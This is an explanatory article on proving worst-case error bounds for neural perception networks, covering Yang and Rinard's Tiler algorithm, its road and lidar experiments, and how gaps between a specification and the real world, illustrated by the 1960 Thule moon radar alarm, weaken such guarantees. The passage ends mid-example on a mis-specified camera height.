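# Verified perception and the real world: how worst-case guarantees depend on the specification

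## What does it mean to verify a perception system?

A perception system uses sensor data, such as camera images or radar echoes, to estimate facts about the world, like where the lane runs, how far away an aircraft is, or whether a missile is coming. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that its estimate is right, or close enough, for every input in a defined set. Engineers want these proofs for cars and aircraft, where a rare error can kill people. Every proof depends on a description of the world that someone wrote beforehand, and that description can leave something out.

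On 30 September 1960, the first radar site of the United States' Ballistic Missile Early Warning System began work at Thule, Greenland. Five days later it raised an alarm. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system had mistaken echoes from the moon for a potential missile threat. The radars could detect missiles out to some 3,000 miles, a distance from which an echo returns in about three hundredths of a second. Echoes from the moon, 240,000 miles away, took 2.6 seconds, but according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, they looked exactly like reflections from much nearer missiles on the screens.

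How close the alarm came to disaster is less clear. Time described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the system indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and notes that some accounts describe calm officers while others describe near panic. Wainstein and colleagues give a much less dramatic account, in which the system predicted no impact points and both the air defence command and the bomber command treated the alarm as false. Their study probably deserves more weight than a magazine profile. Nobody disputes that the moon set off the alarm, and Wright adds that no one had considered this problem during the design. Engineers later improved the filtering of unwanted echoes to prevent it from happening again.

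### A proof about a model

In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used the alarm set off by the moonrise to attack the idea of proving programs correct. He saw no reason to think a proof would have prevented the alarm.

Smith describes a correctness proof as a link between two formal texts. The program gives the steps, and the specification describes the result they should produce. The proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Smith's example is a program for factoring a number C, whose specification requires only numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C satisfies this specification. For 14, it returns 1 and 14, although the user wanted 2 and 7. Forbidding the answer 1 does not fix the specification, because −1 and −14 still satisfy it. Smith therefore wanted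 to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency".

A deeper problem is that the program and the specification are both written in terms of a model, which is a simplified picture of the world. Logicians have a good theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith wrote that there is no theory of how the model relates to the world. The warning program got the moon wrong because its model was too simple, not because it failed in the model's terms. Simulation would not have helped much either, since a simulator also runs on a model. Smith did concede that attempting a proof is useful, because it forces people to spell out the model, and they often find bugs while doing so.

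In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin replied to Smith that almost everybody in software engineering already knows that a proved program may not do what its users intend, and that abstraction need not distort. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores nearly everything about them, yet the number is exactly right. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel differs because it is a separate object that imitates the real one only in some respects, and Ladkin granted that Smith's doubt may be appropriate for imitations. A mathematical model of a camera or a radar is an imitation in this sense. Ladkin's objection is therefore persuasive for programs that do arithmetic, but it does little to weaken Smith's point about the moon. Much the same dispute has since resumed over formal guarantees for AI.

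### Testing and worst-case guarantees

Most modern perception systems contain a neural network, a function f that alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones and whose numerical settings are learned from examples. Here, a perception network is one that takes a sensor reading x and returns an estimate f(x). Nobody programs in a rule for what a lane looks like, which makes the network awkward to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that people who could supply one would probably not need the network.

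The usual alternative is testing. Engineers run the network on readings with known answers and count the errors. This estimates average performance on readings like those in the sample, but it cannot rule out a bad error on one of the many readings nobody tried. Even a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible forms, a number with 2,467 digits.

A worst-case guarantee is a proved bound on the error that holds for every input in a defined set, tried or not. The tools that produce such proofs work on whole regions of inputs at once. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of the property:

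x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

A verifier tries to prove that whenever the input lies in the region D_in, the output lies in the region D_out, or to find a counterexample. Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard (NP-complete for the most common kinds of network and property). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that practical tools therefore often compute bounds on the output that are wide enough to allow for their own approximation errors. With such bounds, a tool may fail to prove a true property, but it cannot prove a false one.

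The form does not determine what D_in and D_out should be. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) follows common usage in defining a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the network's inputs and one on its outputs. Neither condition has to refer to the real world.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

The property that researchers have studied most is robustness to small changes in the input. Local robustness starts from one example c, usually an image that a person has labelled, and requires the network to give the same class for every input within a distance ε of it:

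‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ class of f(x) = class of f(c)

A local robustness guarantee is useful because tiny changes to an image can flip a network's answer. But it only shows that the network answers consistently within a region around a labelled example. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that the labelled example is the only input in that region with a defined right answer.

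A network that estimates how far a camera is from the middle of a road could return zero for every image. It would be perfectly stable, but wrong whenever the camera is off the centreline. Requiring the right answer at each labelled example rules out some such networks, but the true answer may still vary within the region around the example. If the camera moves slightly, the image and the correct offset both change slightly, so an output that stays constant becomes less accurate. This is less of a problem with classes such as "car" and "lorry", because a small enough change to a picture of a car usually leaves it a picture of a car. Robustness and a correct label together then guarantee correctness within that small region. The guarantee doesn't cover camera images that fall between the regions, and each region contains many images with specks and noise that no camera would ever take.

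### The state space, the observation process and the ground truth

Yang and Rinard's way out was to define correctness by starting from the world instead of from labelled images. Their test case was a simulated straight road with a centreline and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height photographs it, and a network estimates the camera's position from the 32 × 32 image. The specification, as the word is used from here on, has these parts:

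- The state space S is the set of world states that the proof covers. In the road case a state is a pair (δ, θ), where δ is the camera's sideways offset, between −40 and 40 units (roughly two metres either way), and θ is its viewing angle, between −60° and 60°.
- The observation process g assigns to each state s the set g(s) of all readings that the state can produce. For the road, g traces a ray from each pixel through the camera's focal point to the scene and takes the brightness found there. Each position then yields one image, but with sensor noise, say, g(s) would hold many.
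- The ground-truth function λ gives the correct output λ(s) for each state. If the network is estimating offset, λ(δ, θ) is simply δ.

Together S and g fix the verified input set, which Yang and Rinard call the feasible input space. It holds every reading that some covered state can produce:

X̃ = { x : x ∈ g(s) for some s ∈ S }

Correct perception then has a general form. For some number Δ,

for every s ∈ S and every x ∈ g(s), d(f(x), λ(s)) ≤ Δ

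where d measures the size of an error. For a numerical estimate d is the absolute difference. For a classifier d is 0 when the class is right and 1 when it is wrong, so any bound below 1 means that the classifier is right throughout. Yang and Rinard computed bounds of this form for their road network with an algorithm called Tiler.

The bound has to hold for every covered state that could produce a given reading, however unlikely that state is. Two states that produce the same reading, called indistinguishable states, can have different correct answers. The bound must then hold for both answers, so Δ cannot be zero however good the network is.

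The Thule alarm fits these terms well. If the warning system had come with a proof whose S contained missiles on many trajectories, and empty skies, but no moon, the moonrise would have been an omitted state. If the screens looked as Time described, a missile could have produced the same reading as the moon's echo, so the reading belonged to the verified input set even though the state behind it did not belong to S. The theorem would still have been true that night, but nobody could have discovered from the reading alone that it did not apply.

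### Where the world enters the argument

Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of what software is supposed to achieve, had their own version of Smith's problem, and they made it precise. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed the framework in the 1990s and set it out in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world outside the machine. Domain knowledge D consists of statements about that world which are supposed to hold whatever the machine does. The machine's own specification, written Spec here, constrains only its behaviour at the interface, in terms of signals that machine and world share. It is a narrower thing than the combination of S, g and λ. The formula is

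D, Spec ⊢ R

and it means that R follows logically from D and Spec with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, warns that hardware can perform correctly and software can satisfy its specification while the results are disastrous.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses a car's automatic handbrake to show how a requirement can depend on assumptions about the world. The brake should release exactly when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so it switches the brake off when the signal for engine speed rises. The argument that this will work needs four pieces of domain knowledge: the signal follows the engine's speed, the brake responds to the controller, the engine speeds up exactly when somebody presses the accelerator, and people press the accelerator exactly when they want to set off. If all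 four hold, the requirement is met.

On a hot day, the air conditioner starts and the engine speeds up without anyone pressing the pedal, so the brake releases. The software has met its specification, and a proof of the software would still be valid, but one of the statements in D was false. If that statement is corrected, R no longer follows. Van Lamsweerde's possible repairs include a dedicated release button, which removes the need to infer from the engine what the driver wants.

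The same argument applies to perception. Let s* be the actual state of the world at some moment and x* the actual sensor reading. The requirement is that the estimate f(x*) lies within Δ of the answer the vehicle needs. The proved bound serves as Spec, and D must state that s* belongs to S, that x* belongs to g(s*), and that λ(s*) is the needed answer. The requirement then follows from applying the bound to s* and x*. If any of the three statements in D is false, the requirement no longer follows, even though the network and its proof are unchanged. A specification gap is a difference between the specification and the world that can make this inference fail.

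Jackson illustrates an unreliable link between state and reading with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, rather than the valve's position.

The domain knowledge D is about the world, so proof alone cannot establish it. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, separate the mathematical task of proving things about a model from the empirical task of showing that the model is correct. They also list three options for engineers when the deduction fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge means adding assumptions, which is easy to do on paper, and a false assumption completes the proof as well as a true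 one.

All of this concerns a single reading. In use, a perception network works inside a closed loop of sensing, estimating, acting and moving. Each action changes the state behind the next reading, and small errors can accumulate. Verifying the loop therefore takes more than a bound on f. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) bounds the images that the current states can produce, then the actions that the controller can take on those images, and then the states that follow.

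Manufacturers describe a system's operational design domain in words. This is the set of conditions in which the system is declared fit to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. It is usually far wider than any S in a proof. Yang and Rinard's S varies an offset and an angle, whereas even "dry motorways in daylight" includes other vehicles, low sun, worn paint and dirt on the lens.

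## How is a worst-case proof of correct perception carried out?

To check a perception network on a single state, an engineer picks a camera position, generates the image that the observation process g assigns to it, runs the network, and compares the estimate with the ground truth. Repeating this for every state is impossible, because even a straight road with two state variables has infinitely many camera positions. Tiler, the algorithm that Yang and Rinard published in 2019 and later extended, instead divides the state space into small pieces and checks all the states in a piece at once.

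### The five steps

1. Divide the state space S into tiles that together cover it. On the road, a tile is a small rectangle of offsets and angles.
2. For each tile, find an interval [l, u] that contains the correct answer λ(s) for every state s in the tile.
3. Find a box B that contains every image that g can produce from the tile. The box gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness.
4. Bound the network's output over the box, by finding l′ and u′ such that l′ ≤ f(x) ≤ u′ for every image x in B.
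5. Compute the tile's error bound, e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The largest e over all the tiles is the global bound, which is the Δ in the general definition of correct perception. Tiler can also give a local bound for a single image by taking the largest e among the tiles whose boxes contain that image.

In an invented example, the camera's true offset within a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 units, and the network's outputs over the box range from 9.4 to 10.9. The worst possible overestimate is an output of 10.9 when the true offset is 10.0, an error of 0.9. The worst underestimate is an output of 9.4 when the true offset is 10.1, an error of 0.7. So e = 0.9, and no camera position in the tile can lead to a larger error.

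Tiler finds the box by working out each pixel's range from the geometry of the scene. In the road scene, pixels in the upper half of the image always show the sky, so their range is a single value. A ray through a pixel in the lower half meets the road, and as the camera moves within the tile, the meeting point covers a patch of road. Brightness on this road depends only on the sideways distance from the centreline, so Tiler only has to compute how far the patch extends to the left and right. Yang and Rinard show that these extremes can occur only at the corners of the tile or, on the edges where the offset is smallest or largest, at an angle where the ray points straight across the road, so a few calculations cover every position in the tile. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that shows only bare road has the range [0.3, 0.3], while a pixel whose patch crosses the edge of a side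 line may have the range [0.3, 1.0].

The box has the shape that tools for proving local robustness already handle, except that its width differs from pixel to pixel. Yang and Rinard could therefore borrow such a tool for bounding the output, which is the slow part. Their network has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, with ReLUs in between. A ReLU is a function that leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The tool translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between known bounds p < 0 and q > 0, its output y must satisfy

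y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − p(1 − a),  y ≤ qa,  with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. If z cannot change sign anywhere in the box, the switch a is unnecessary. Each remaining switch can double the number of cases the solver has to consider. For each tile, the solver handles four problems: finding the smallest and largest possible values of the estimated offset and of the estimated angle.

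### The road experiment

Yang and Rinard trained their network on 130,000 generated images, using camera positions that extended a little beyond S. They then divided S into tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gave 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles and 3.84 million optimisation problems. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem.

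To see how tight the bounds were, they also sampled camera positions on a finer grid inside each tile and recorded the network's actual errors.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range covered by S | 80 units | 120° |
| Proved global bound | 12.66 units (15.8% of the range) | 7.13° (5.9%) |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (11.4%) | 4.08° (3.4%) |
| Gap between bound and sampled error, in 99% of the state space | below 1.41 units | below 1.9° |

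The true maximum offset error must lie between 9.12 and 12.66 units. At roughly five centimetres per unit, the proved upper bound is about 63 centimetres, which is large for a lane 2.5 metres wide. The bound is much smaller away from the worst tiles, and across 99% of the state space it is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. That percentage measures area on the offset–angle grid, not driving time, so a car that was often in one of the bad positions would benefit little from it.

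Sampling also found large errors in most of the regions with large bounds. The global bound is therefore weak mainly because the network was inaccurate in places. The map of tile bounds shows where, which average accuracy on a test set would have hidden.

### Why the bounds are loose

The error bound is loose partly because Tiler compares intervals. In a tile where the offset ranges from 10.0 to 10.1, a perfect network's outputs also range from 10.0 to 10.1. Tiler still gives it an error bound of 0.1, because it compares the highest output with the lowest true answer without checking whether they belong to the same state. This loss cannot exceed the spread of true answers in the tile, so in the road experiment it accounts for at most 0.1 of the 3.54 units between the proved bound and the largest sampled error.

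The rest must come from sampling that missed the worst positions, or from the boxes. A box lets every pixel vary independently, but when the camera shifts sideways, the edge of a line moves across neighbouring pixels and they change together. The box therefore also contains images that no camera position produces, such as one in which a pixel shows the line at its leftmost position while the pixel beside it shows the line at its rightmost. The output bound has to hold for these images too.

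Smaller tiles reduce both kinds of looseness, but halving the sides of a tile quadruples the number of tiles. Larger tiles save time only up to a point. Yang and Rinard tried side lengths from 0.05 to 0.8, and the total time went up again above 0.2, because a bigger box leaves more ReLUs that can switch and makes each problem much harder.

Adaptive tiling uses tiles of different sizes. Tiler starts with tiles of side 0.2 and splits a tile into four if its bound exceeds a chosen limit or the solver runs past five seconds, stopping at a side of 0.05. With limits of 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees, this verified 99.7% of the state space in 9.05 hours. A uniform grid of the smallest tiles took 45.5 hours to verify the same share, and a uniform grid of side 0.2 verified only 85.2%. Adaptive tiling was faster than the fine grid because more than 80% of the state space needed no splitting.

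Yang and Rinard chose these limits as an example, using the 99th percentiles from their earlier run rather than a vehicle's requirements. The 99.7% is therefore good evidence about speed but weak evidence about whether the network is fit for use. Tiler failed to prove the limits in the other 0.3%, where the network may or may not exceed them.

### A sensor with unbounded noise

Yang and Rinard's second experiment uses a simulated lidar that, unlike the simulated road camera, is noisy. The lidar faces a road sign and sends out 32 × 32 = 1,024 laser beams, each of which returns the distance to the first thing it hits. A network has to classify the sign as a square, a triangle or a circle. A state consists of the lidar's distance from the sign (30 to 60 units), its angle (−45° to 45°) and the sign's shape, and λ returns the shape.

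Since the answer is now a class, the last two steps change. Every tile contains only one shape, and the solver looks for the smallest margin by which the network's score for that shape exceeds its score for each other shape. If no margin can be negative, the network is right everywhere in the box and e = 0. Otherwise e = 1, and Tiler gives no guarantee for the tile.

The noise is a harder problem. Yang and Rinard gave each measurement a normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 units. Such errors can be arbitrarily large, so strictly speaking any state could produce any set of distances, however unlikely. States with different sign shapes would then all be indistinguishable, and no network could pass.

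Their solution is to cut off the tails. Tiler first finds the shortest and longest noise-free distance that each beam can measure within the tile, and then extends that range by 5σ, or 1.5 units, at both ends. The chance that the noise on one beam exceeds 5σ is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that all 1,024 beams stay within their ranges is therefore at least

(1 − 5.7 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.9994.

The guarantee is now that, for every state in a verified tile, the network gives the right answer with a probability of at least 0.999. It still holds for the worst-case state, but it no longer covers every noisy reading. About one reading in 1,700 may fall outside the box, where the network may well be right but nothing has been proved. For a sensor that takes ten readings a second, that is about one every three minutes. Extending the ranges to 6σ would reduce the rate to about one in 500,000, but the boxes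 would be bigger and fewer tiles would be verified. Both figures assume that a real sensor's errors follow the normal curve that far out.

With 5,400 tiles for each shape, Tiler verified 96.9% of the state space in 17,124 seconds, and it proved the network right, in this probabilistic sense, for every triangular sign. Adaptive tiling raised the share to 98.6% and cut the time to 7,563 seconds. Yang and Rinard also tried a binarised network, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and whose internal signals can only be 0 or 1. For this network, a solver for logical formulas verified 98.3% of the state space in 34.8 seconds. The network's design can evidently affect verification time as much as the size of the tiles does.

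Some of the misclassified readings in failed tiles did not resemble the true shape at all, and were in the box only because it was too big. Others looked much like the true shape, but the network still got them wrong. A tile can therefore fail because of a fault in the network or only because the box is too big, and someone has to look at the readings to find out which.

### What another state variable costs

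If Tiler divides the range of each state variable into intervals, the number of tiles is the product of the numbers of intervals:

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × n_k

Dividing each of k variables into n intervals gives nᵏ combinations of intervals. The road scene has two variables, and everything else in it is constant. In Yang and Rinard's list of constants, the camera is 20 units above the road, the lane is 50 units wide, the lines are 4 units wide with a fixed brightness, and the sky is black.

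If the proof also had to cover different camera heights, and the range of heights were divided into 100 intervals, the 15 hours would become 1,500 at the same time per tile, or about two months on the same 40 processors. Adding the brightness of the lines, also with 100 intervals, would raise the total to 17 years. Extra processors help because the tiles are independent, but each new variable multiplies the work again. Adaptive tiling slows this growth but doesn't eliminate it, since halving a tile along each of k variables produces 2ᵏ smaller ones. Yang and Rinard therefore expected their method to suit problems with few state variables, even if the images have many pixels.

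One can include a variable such as camera height with less computation by letting g(s) contain the images from every height in the range, instead of dividing the range into intervals. The number of tiles stays the same, but each box has to hold more images, so the bounds get looser. This may be a good tradeoff for a variable that barely affects the image.

Leaving the variable out takes even less computation and also makes the results look better. The boxes are smaller, so the bounds are tighter, and Tiler verifies a larger share of the state space because the unlisted states do not count towards the total. An author with limited computing resources who wants a strong theorem therefore has two reasons to keep S small that are unrelated to whether the variable matters on a real road.

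Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2019, so each tile takes less computation to check. The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, bounds each nonlinear function above and below with linear functions and splits a region when the result is inconclusive. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once on a graphics processor, whereas mixed-integer programs typically scale poorly. Progress is uneven, however. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) still called neural network verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the next year's contest alpha-beta-CROWN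 proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. It proved only 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers that the tool's developers had shrunk to around 70,000 parameters for a benchmark.

Nearly all of the competition's image problems concern small changes to a single picture, so these sizes do not apply directly to a proof about a whole state space. The competition's camera-motion benchmark covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a single tile in the road experiment spans five millimetres and S spans four metres.

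### What the soundness theorem requires

Yang and Rinard prove that the global bound holds for every image in the verified input set, provided that four conditions are met:

- **Coverage.** The images that g produces from the tiles together include the whole verified input set.
- **True answers.** For every image in that set, and every correct answer the image could have, some tile contains the image and has that answer between its l and u.
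- **Boxes.** Each box contains all the images from its tile.
- **Output bounds.** The network's output stays between l′ and u′ for every image in the box.

For any image x in the verified input set and any correct answer y it could have, the conditions on coverage and true answers guarantee that some tile contains x and has l ≤ y ≤ u. The tile's box also contains x, so l′ ≤ f(x) ≤ u′. Then f(x) − y is at most u′ − l, and y − f(x) is at most u − l′. So the error is at most that tile's e, which is at most the global bound. The same argument proves the theorem for the local bound, and a similar one works for classes.

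The condition on true answers also covers different states that produce the same image. If two such states lie in different tiles, their shared image is in both tiles' boxes, and each tile's bound accounts for the true answer of the state in that tile.

An ordinary software bug can break these conditions. A mistake in the geometry can make a box too small, and a solver can return a wrong bound. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, had at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample. Comparing the results of several solvers, or having a separate program check their proofs, can catch such mistakes.

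These checks would not reveal a wrong specification. The coverage condition compares the tiles with S and g, but not S with the situations a car will meet. The condition on the boxes compares them with the images that g generates, not with photographs. The condition on true answers uses λ as the standard, so it cannot show that λ is wrong. The output bounds concern only the network and the boxes. Yang and Rinard stated the conditions without reference to a particular state space or observation process so that the theorem would apply to other problems, which means that it also applies when the specification describes the road poorly.

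Suppose a manufacturer mounts the camera 24 units (1.2 metres) above the road instead of 20 (1 metre). The tiles, boxes and output bounds do not change, so all four conditions still hold and the theorem remains true of images taken from 20 units, but the car takes its images from 24. The old boxes can fail their condition only if someone measures the camera and corrects g, because they may no longer contain the images that the new g produces.

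## What does each kind of error in the specification do to the guarantee?

The effect of a specification error, such as a wrong camera height, on the guarantee depends on the error's kind and size. If the error has a known limit, the guarantee usually still holds, but with a larger bound. Other errors invalidate the guarantee, and some of these can't be detected from the image.

S*, g* and λ* are the real counterparts of S, g and λ. S* contains the states in which the vehicle will operate, g*(s) contains the readings its sensor really produces in state s, and λ*(s) is the answer the vehicle needs there. Nobody can write these down in full, but comparing them with S, g and λ shows how each mismatch affects the guarantee. The arguments below are original unless a source is named, and most need only the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the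 distance from B to C).

### Errors on the safe side

The proved bound Δ holds in the real world if S contains every state in S* and if, for each of these states, g(s) contains every reading in g*(s) and λ(s) equals λ*(s). The specification may therefore include camera positions that the car never takes and images that the camera never produces. These extras only loosen the bound or lengthen the computation.

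Control theorists use a similar condition to transfer proofs from a simple model to a real machine. A model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step and in every test case, the set of outputs it can reach contains the set that the real system can reach. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that it is sufficient because the real system's set lies inside the model's, so if the model's set avoids every unsafe region, the real system's set does too.

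Establishing the condition for a real machine is harder. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that a finite number of measurements can confirm it for those measurements but cannot prove it in general. Real images inside g(s) are therefore only evidence of containment, though a single one outside refutes it. The test also requires knowing the true state in which each image was taken, because an image can match the wrong state. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) notes that engineers often do not know the exact initial state and inputs of a real system.

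When the specification is too narrow, the effect on the guarantee depends on the mismatch. In the table, L is an upper limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

| Difference between specification and world | Guaranteed limit on the real error |
|---|---|
| The specification contains every real case | Δ |
| Real images differ from modelled ones by at most ρ per pixel | Δ + Lρ, or a new bound from wider boxes |
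| The true answer differs from the specified one by at most η | Δ + η |
| Images differ by at most ρ and answers by at most η | Δ + Lρ + η |
| The real state is missing from S | None |

### Real images that differ from modelled ones

Suppose every real image from a state s differs from some image in g(s) by at most ρ at each pixel. Tiler's boxes may not contain these real images, but extending each pixel's range from [a, b] to [a − ρ, b + ρ] brings them inside. The solver then has to bound the network's output again over the wider boxes. Some error bounds will rise, but the soundness theorem will cover the real images as well. Yang and Rinard widened their lidar boxes in the same way to allow for noise.

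A cheaper method uses the network's Lipschitz constant. This is a number L such that, for any two images x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (the largest difference in any pixel).

Let e be the proved error bound for the tile that contains s. Then

|f(x*) − λ(s)| ≤ |f(x*) − f(x)| + |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Lρ + e.

The constant L has to hold for the real images as well as for images inside the original boxes. Once an engineer has L, updating the bound for a new measurement of ρ takes one multiplication instead of another long solver run. With an exact solver, widening the boxes by ρ never gives a worse bound than e + Lρ, because every image in a widened box lies within ρ of an image in the original one.

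Small pixel errors can add up. For example, an invented network might multiply each of 1,024 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and add the results. In the worst case, all the pixel errors push the output the same way, so L = 102.4. If ρ is one grey level out of 255, then Lρ is 0.4 units, or two centimetres on the simulated road. If ρ is 5% of the brightness scale, Lρ is 5.1 units, nearly twice the 2.65-unit bound that Tiler proved across 99% of the state space.

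Measuring the mismatch pixel by pixel works much worse for geometric errors. On the simulated road, brightness rises from 0.3 on bare road to 1.0 on a side line over a strip two units wide. If the real line is two units (ten centimetres) from its specified position, some pixel can change by 0.7. A person would hardly notice the difference, but boxes widened by 0.7 would contain almost any picture. The limit ρ suits sensor noise and small calibration errors. For a displaced line or camera, it is more useful to ask which modelled state the real image resembles.

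### Wrong answers and missing states

An error in the ground-truth function carries straight through to the bound. If λ* and λ never differ by more than η,

|f(x) − λ*(s)| ≤ |f(x) − λ(s)| + |λ(s) − λ*(s)| ≤ Δ + η.

If the specification measures offset from a point three centimetres to the side of the camera's true position, η is 0.6 units. An error in a class label can't be corrected by a small amount like this. If the specification labels a circular sign as a square, a proof that the network always agrees with the specification shows that the network is always wrong about that sign.

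A similar argument applies when a real image matches the wrong modelled state. Suppose that the real state s* produces an image that, according to the specification, comes from s. The network's output is then within Δ of λ(s), while the correct answer is λ*(s*). Writing D for the distance between these two answers,

D − Δ ≤ |f(x*) − λ*(s*)| ≤ D + Δ.

The upper limit is the familiar sum. The lower limit is more worrying. Once D exceeds Δ, the proof guarantees that the network makes an error, and improving the network or tightening the proof only makes this error more certain.

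If s* is missing from S, its image may lie outside the verified input set. The theorem then places no limit on the network's output, so two networks with the same proved bound could give opposite answers. If the image also belongs to a covered state, the limits D − Δ and D + Δ apply, but calculating them requires a description of the missing state, and anyone who could describe it could have added it to S.

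If a network's error changes gradually, it can sometimes be bounded just outside S. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume that the error changes at no more than a certain rate as the state moves away from a training example. The error near the example is then at most the error at the example plus this rate times the distance between them. They estimate the rate from dense samples around each example and add a safety margin. A similar argument might cover a viewing angle of 61° when S stops at 60°. But it requires an assumption about the real camera as well as the network, and it doesn't help with a lorry on a road that the specification assumes to be empty, because an empty road doesn't change gradually into one with a lorry on it.

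### The limit for any estimator

Some errors come from the sensor and would remain with a perfect network. For a reading x, collect the correct answers for all the real states that can produce it. Let m be the lowest and M the highest. An estimator sees only x, so it has to return the same value y in all of these states. Its error is M − y in one of them and y − m in another (taking absolute values if y lies outside the range). These two errors add up to at least M − m, so

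worst error at x ≥ (M − m) / 2.

The midpoint between m and M achieves this limit. A classifier cannot choose a midpoint, so if two classes are compatible with the same reading, it must be wrong in one of the cases.

The result is well known in information-based complexity, which studies problems where a computer has only partial information about its input. In *Perspectives on information-based complexity*, Traub and Woźniakowski consider the correct answers for all inputs that share the same information. No algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than the radius of the smallest ball containing these answers, and the largest such radius over all possible information is a sharp lower bound on the worst-case error of any algorithm. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) adds that the best answer is the centre of that ball. The radius is half the spread when the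 answer is a single number, but it can be larger for positions on a plane. If a vehicle could be at any corner of a triangle with one-metre sides, the best guess is still 58 centimetres from each corner.

Noise makes more states indistinguishable. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies the reconstruction of images from incomplete measurements, as in accelerated MRI scans. It credits *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) with the result that any method's worst error is at least half the greatest distance between two objects that could have produced the same noisy measurement. If the noise can be anything smaller than ε, two objects can share a measurement whenever their noise-free measurements are less than 2ε apart. Two road scenes can therefore be indistinguishable even if their noise-free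 images differ slightly.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, wherever such ambiguity exists, a reconstruction method that barely reacts to noise will insert false details into some images. More robust training therefore cannot remove the ambiguity. Reducing it requires changing the problem, either by measuring something else or by narrowing the set of objects considered possible. Engineers may narrow that set only if the excluded objects cannot occur.

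A worst-case limit gives a very rare state the same weight as a common one. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a limit on average performance instead. They calculate how much task-relevant information a sensor provides and use this to derive an upper bound on the expected reward of any control policy, including in multi-step tasks. The bound can show that a sensor is inadequate before anyone trains a network for it, but calculating it requires probabilities for the states.

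Tiler accounts for indistinguishable states within S, so its proved bound can never be lower than half the spread of their answers. A state outside S adds nothing to that spread, so an incomplete S makes the sensor look better than it is. Iagaru and colleagues face the same problem with data. When they calculate the ambiguity from a finite sample of objects, the result approaches the true value from below.

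### A camera mounted ten centimetres too high

As an example based on the dimensions of Yang and Rinard's road, suppose that the real camera is at 22 units instead of the specified 20, and that its true offset is 33. In one version, the road and all its markings are 10% larger than specified, and in the other they match the specification.

| | Specification | Larger road | Standard road |
|---|---|---|---|
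| Camera height | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Lane width | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Line width | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| True offset | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Lane width in the image, if the height were 20 | 50 | 50 | 45.5 |
| Offset in the image, if the height were 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

For a camera at height h and offset δ, the ray through a pixel meets the road at the sideways position δ + hq. The number q depends only on the pixel and the viewing angle, which are the same in all three columns. In the specification the ray lands at 30 + 20q. On the larger road it lands at

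33 + 22q = 1.1 × (30 + 20q).

The ray lands 1.1 times as far from the centreline, but every marking, including the blurred edges of the lines, is also 1.1 times as far out, so the ray hits the same paint. This is true of every pixel, and the sky is black in both cases, so the two images are identical.

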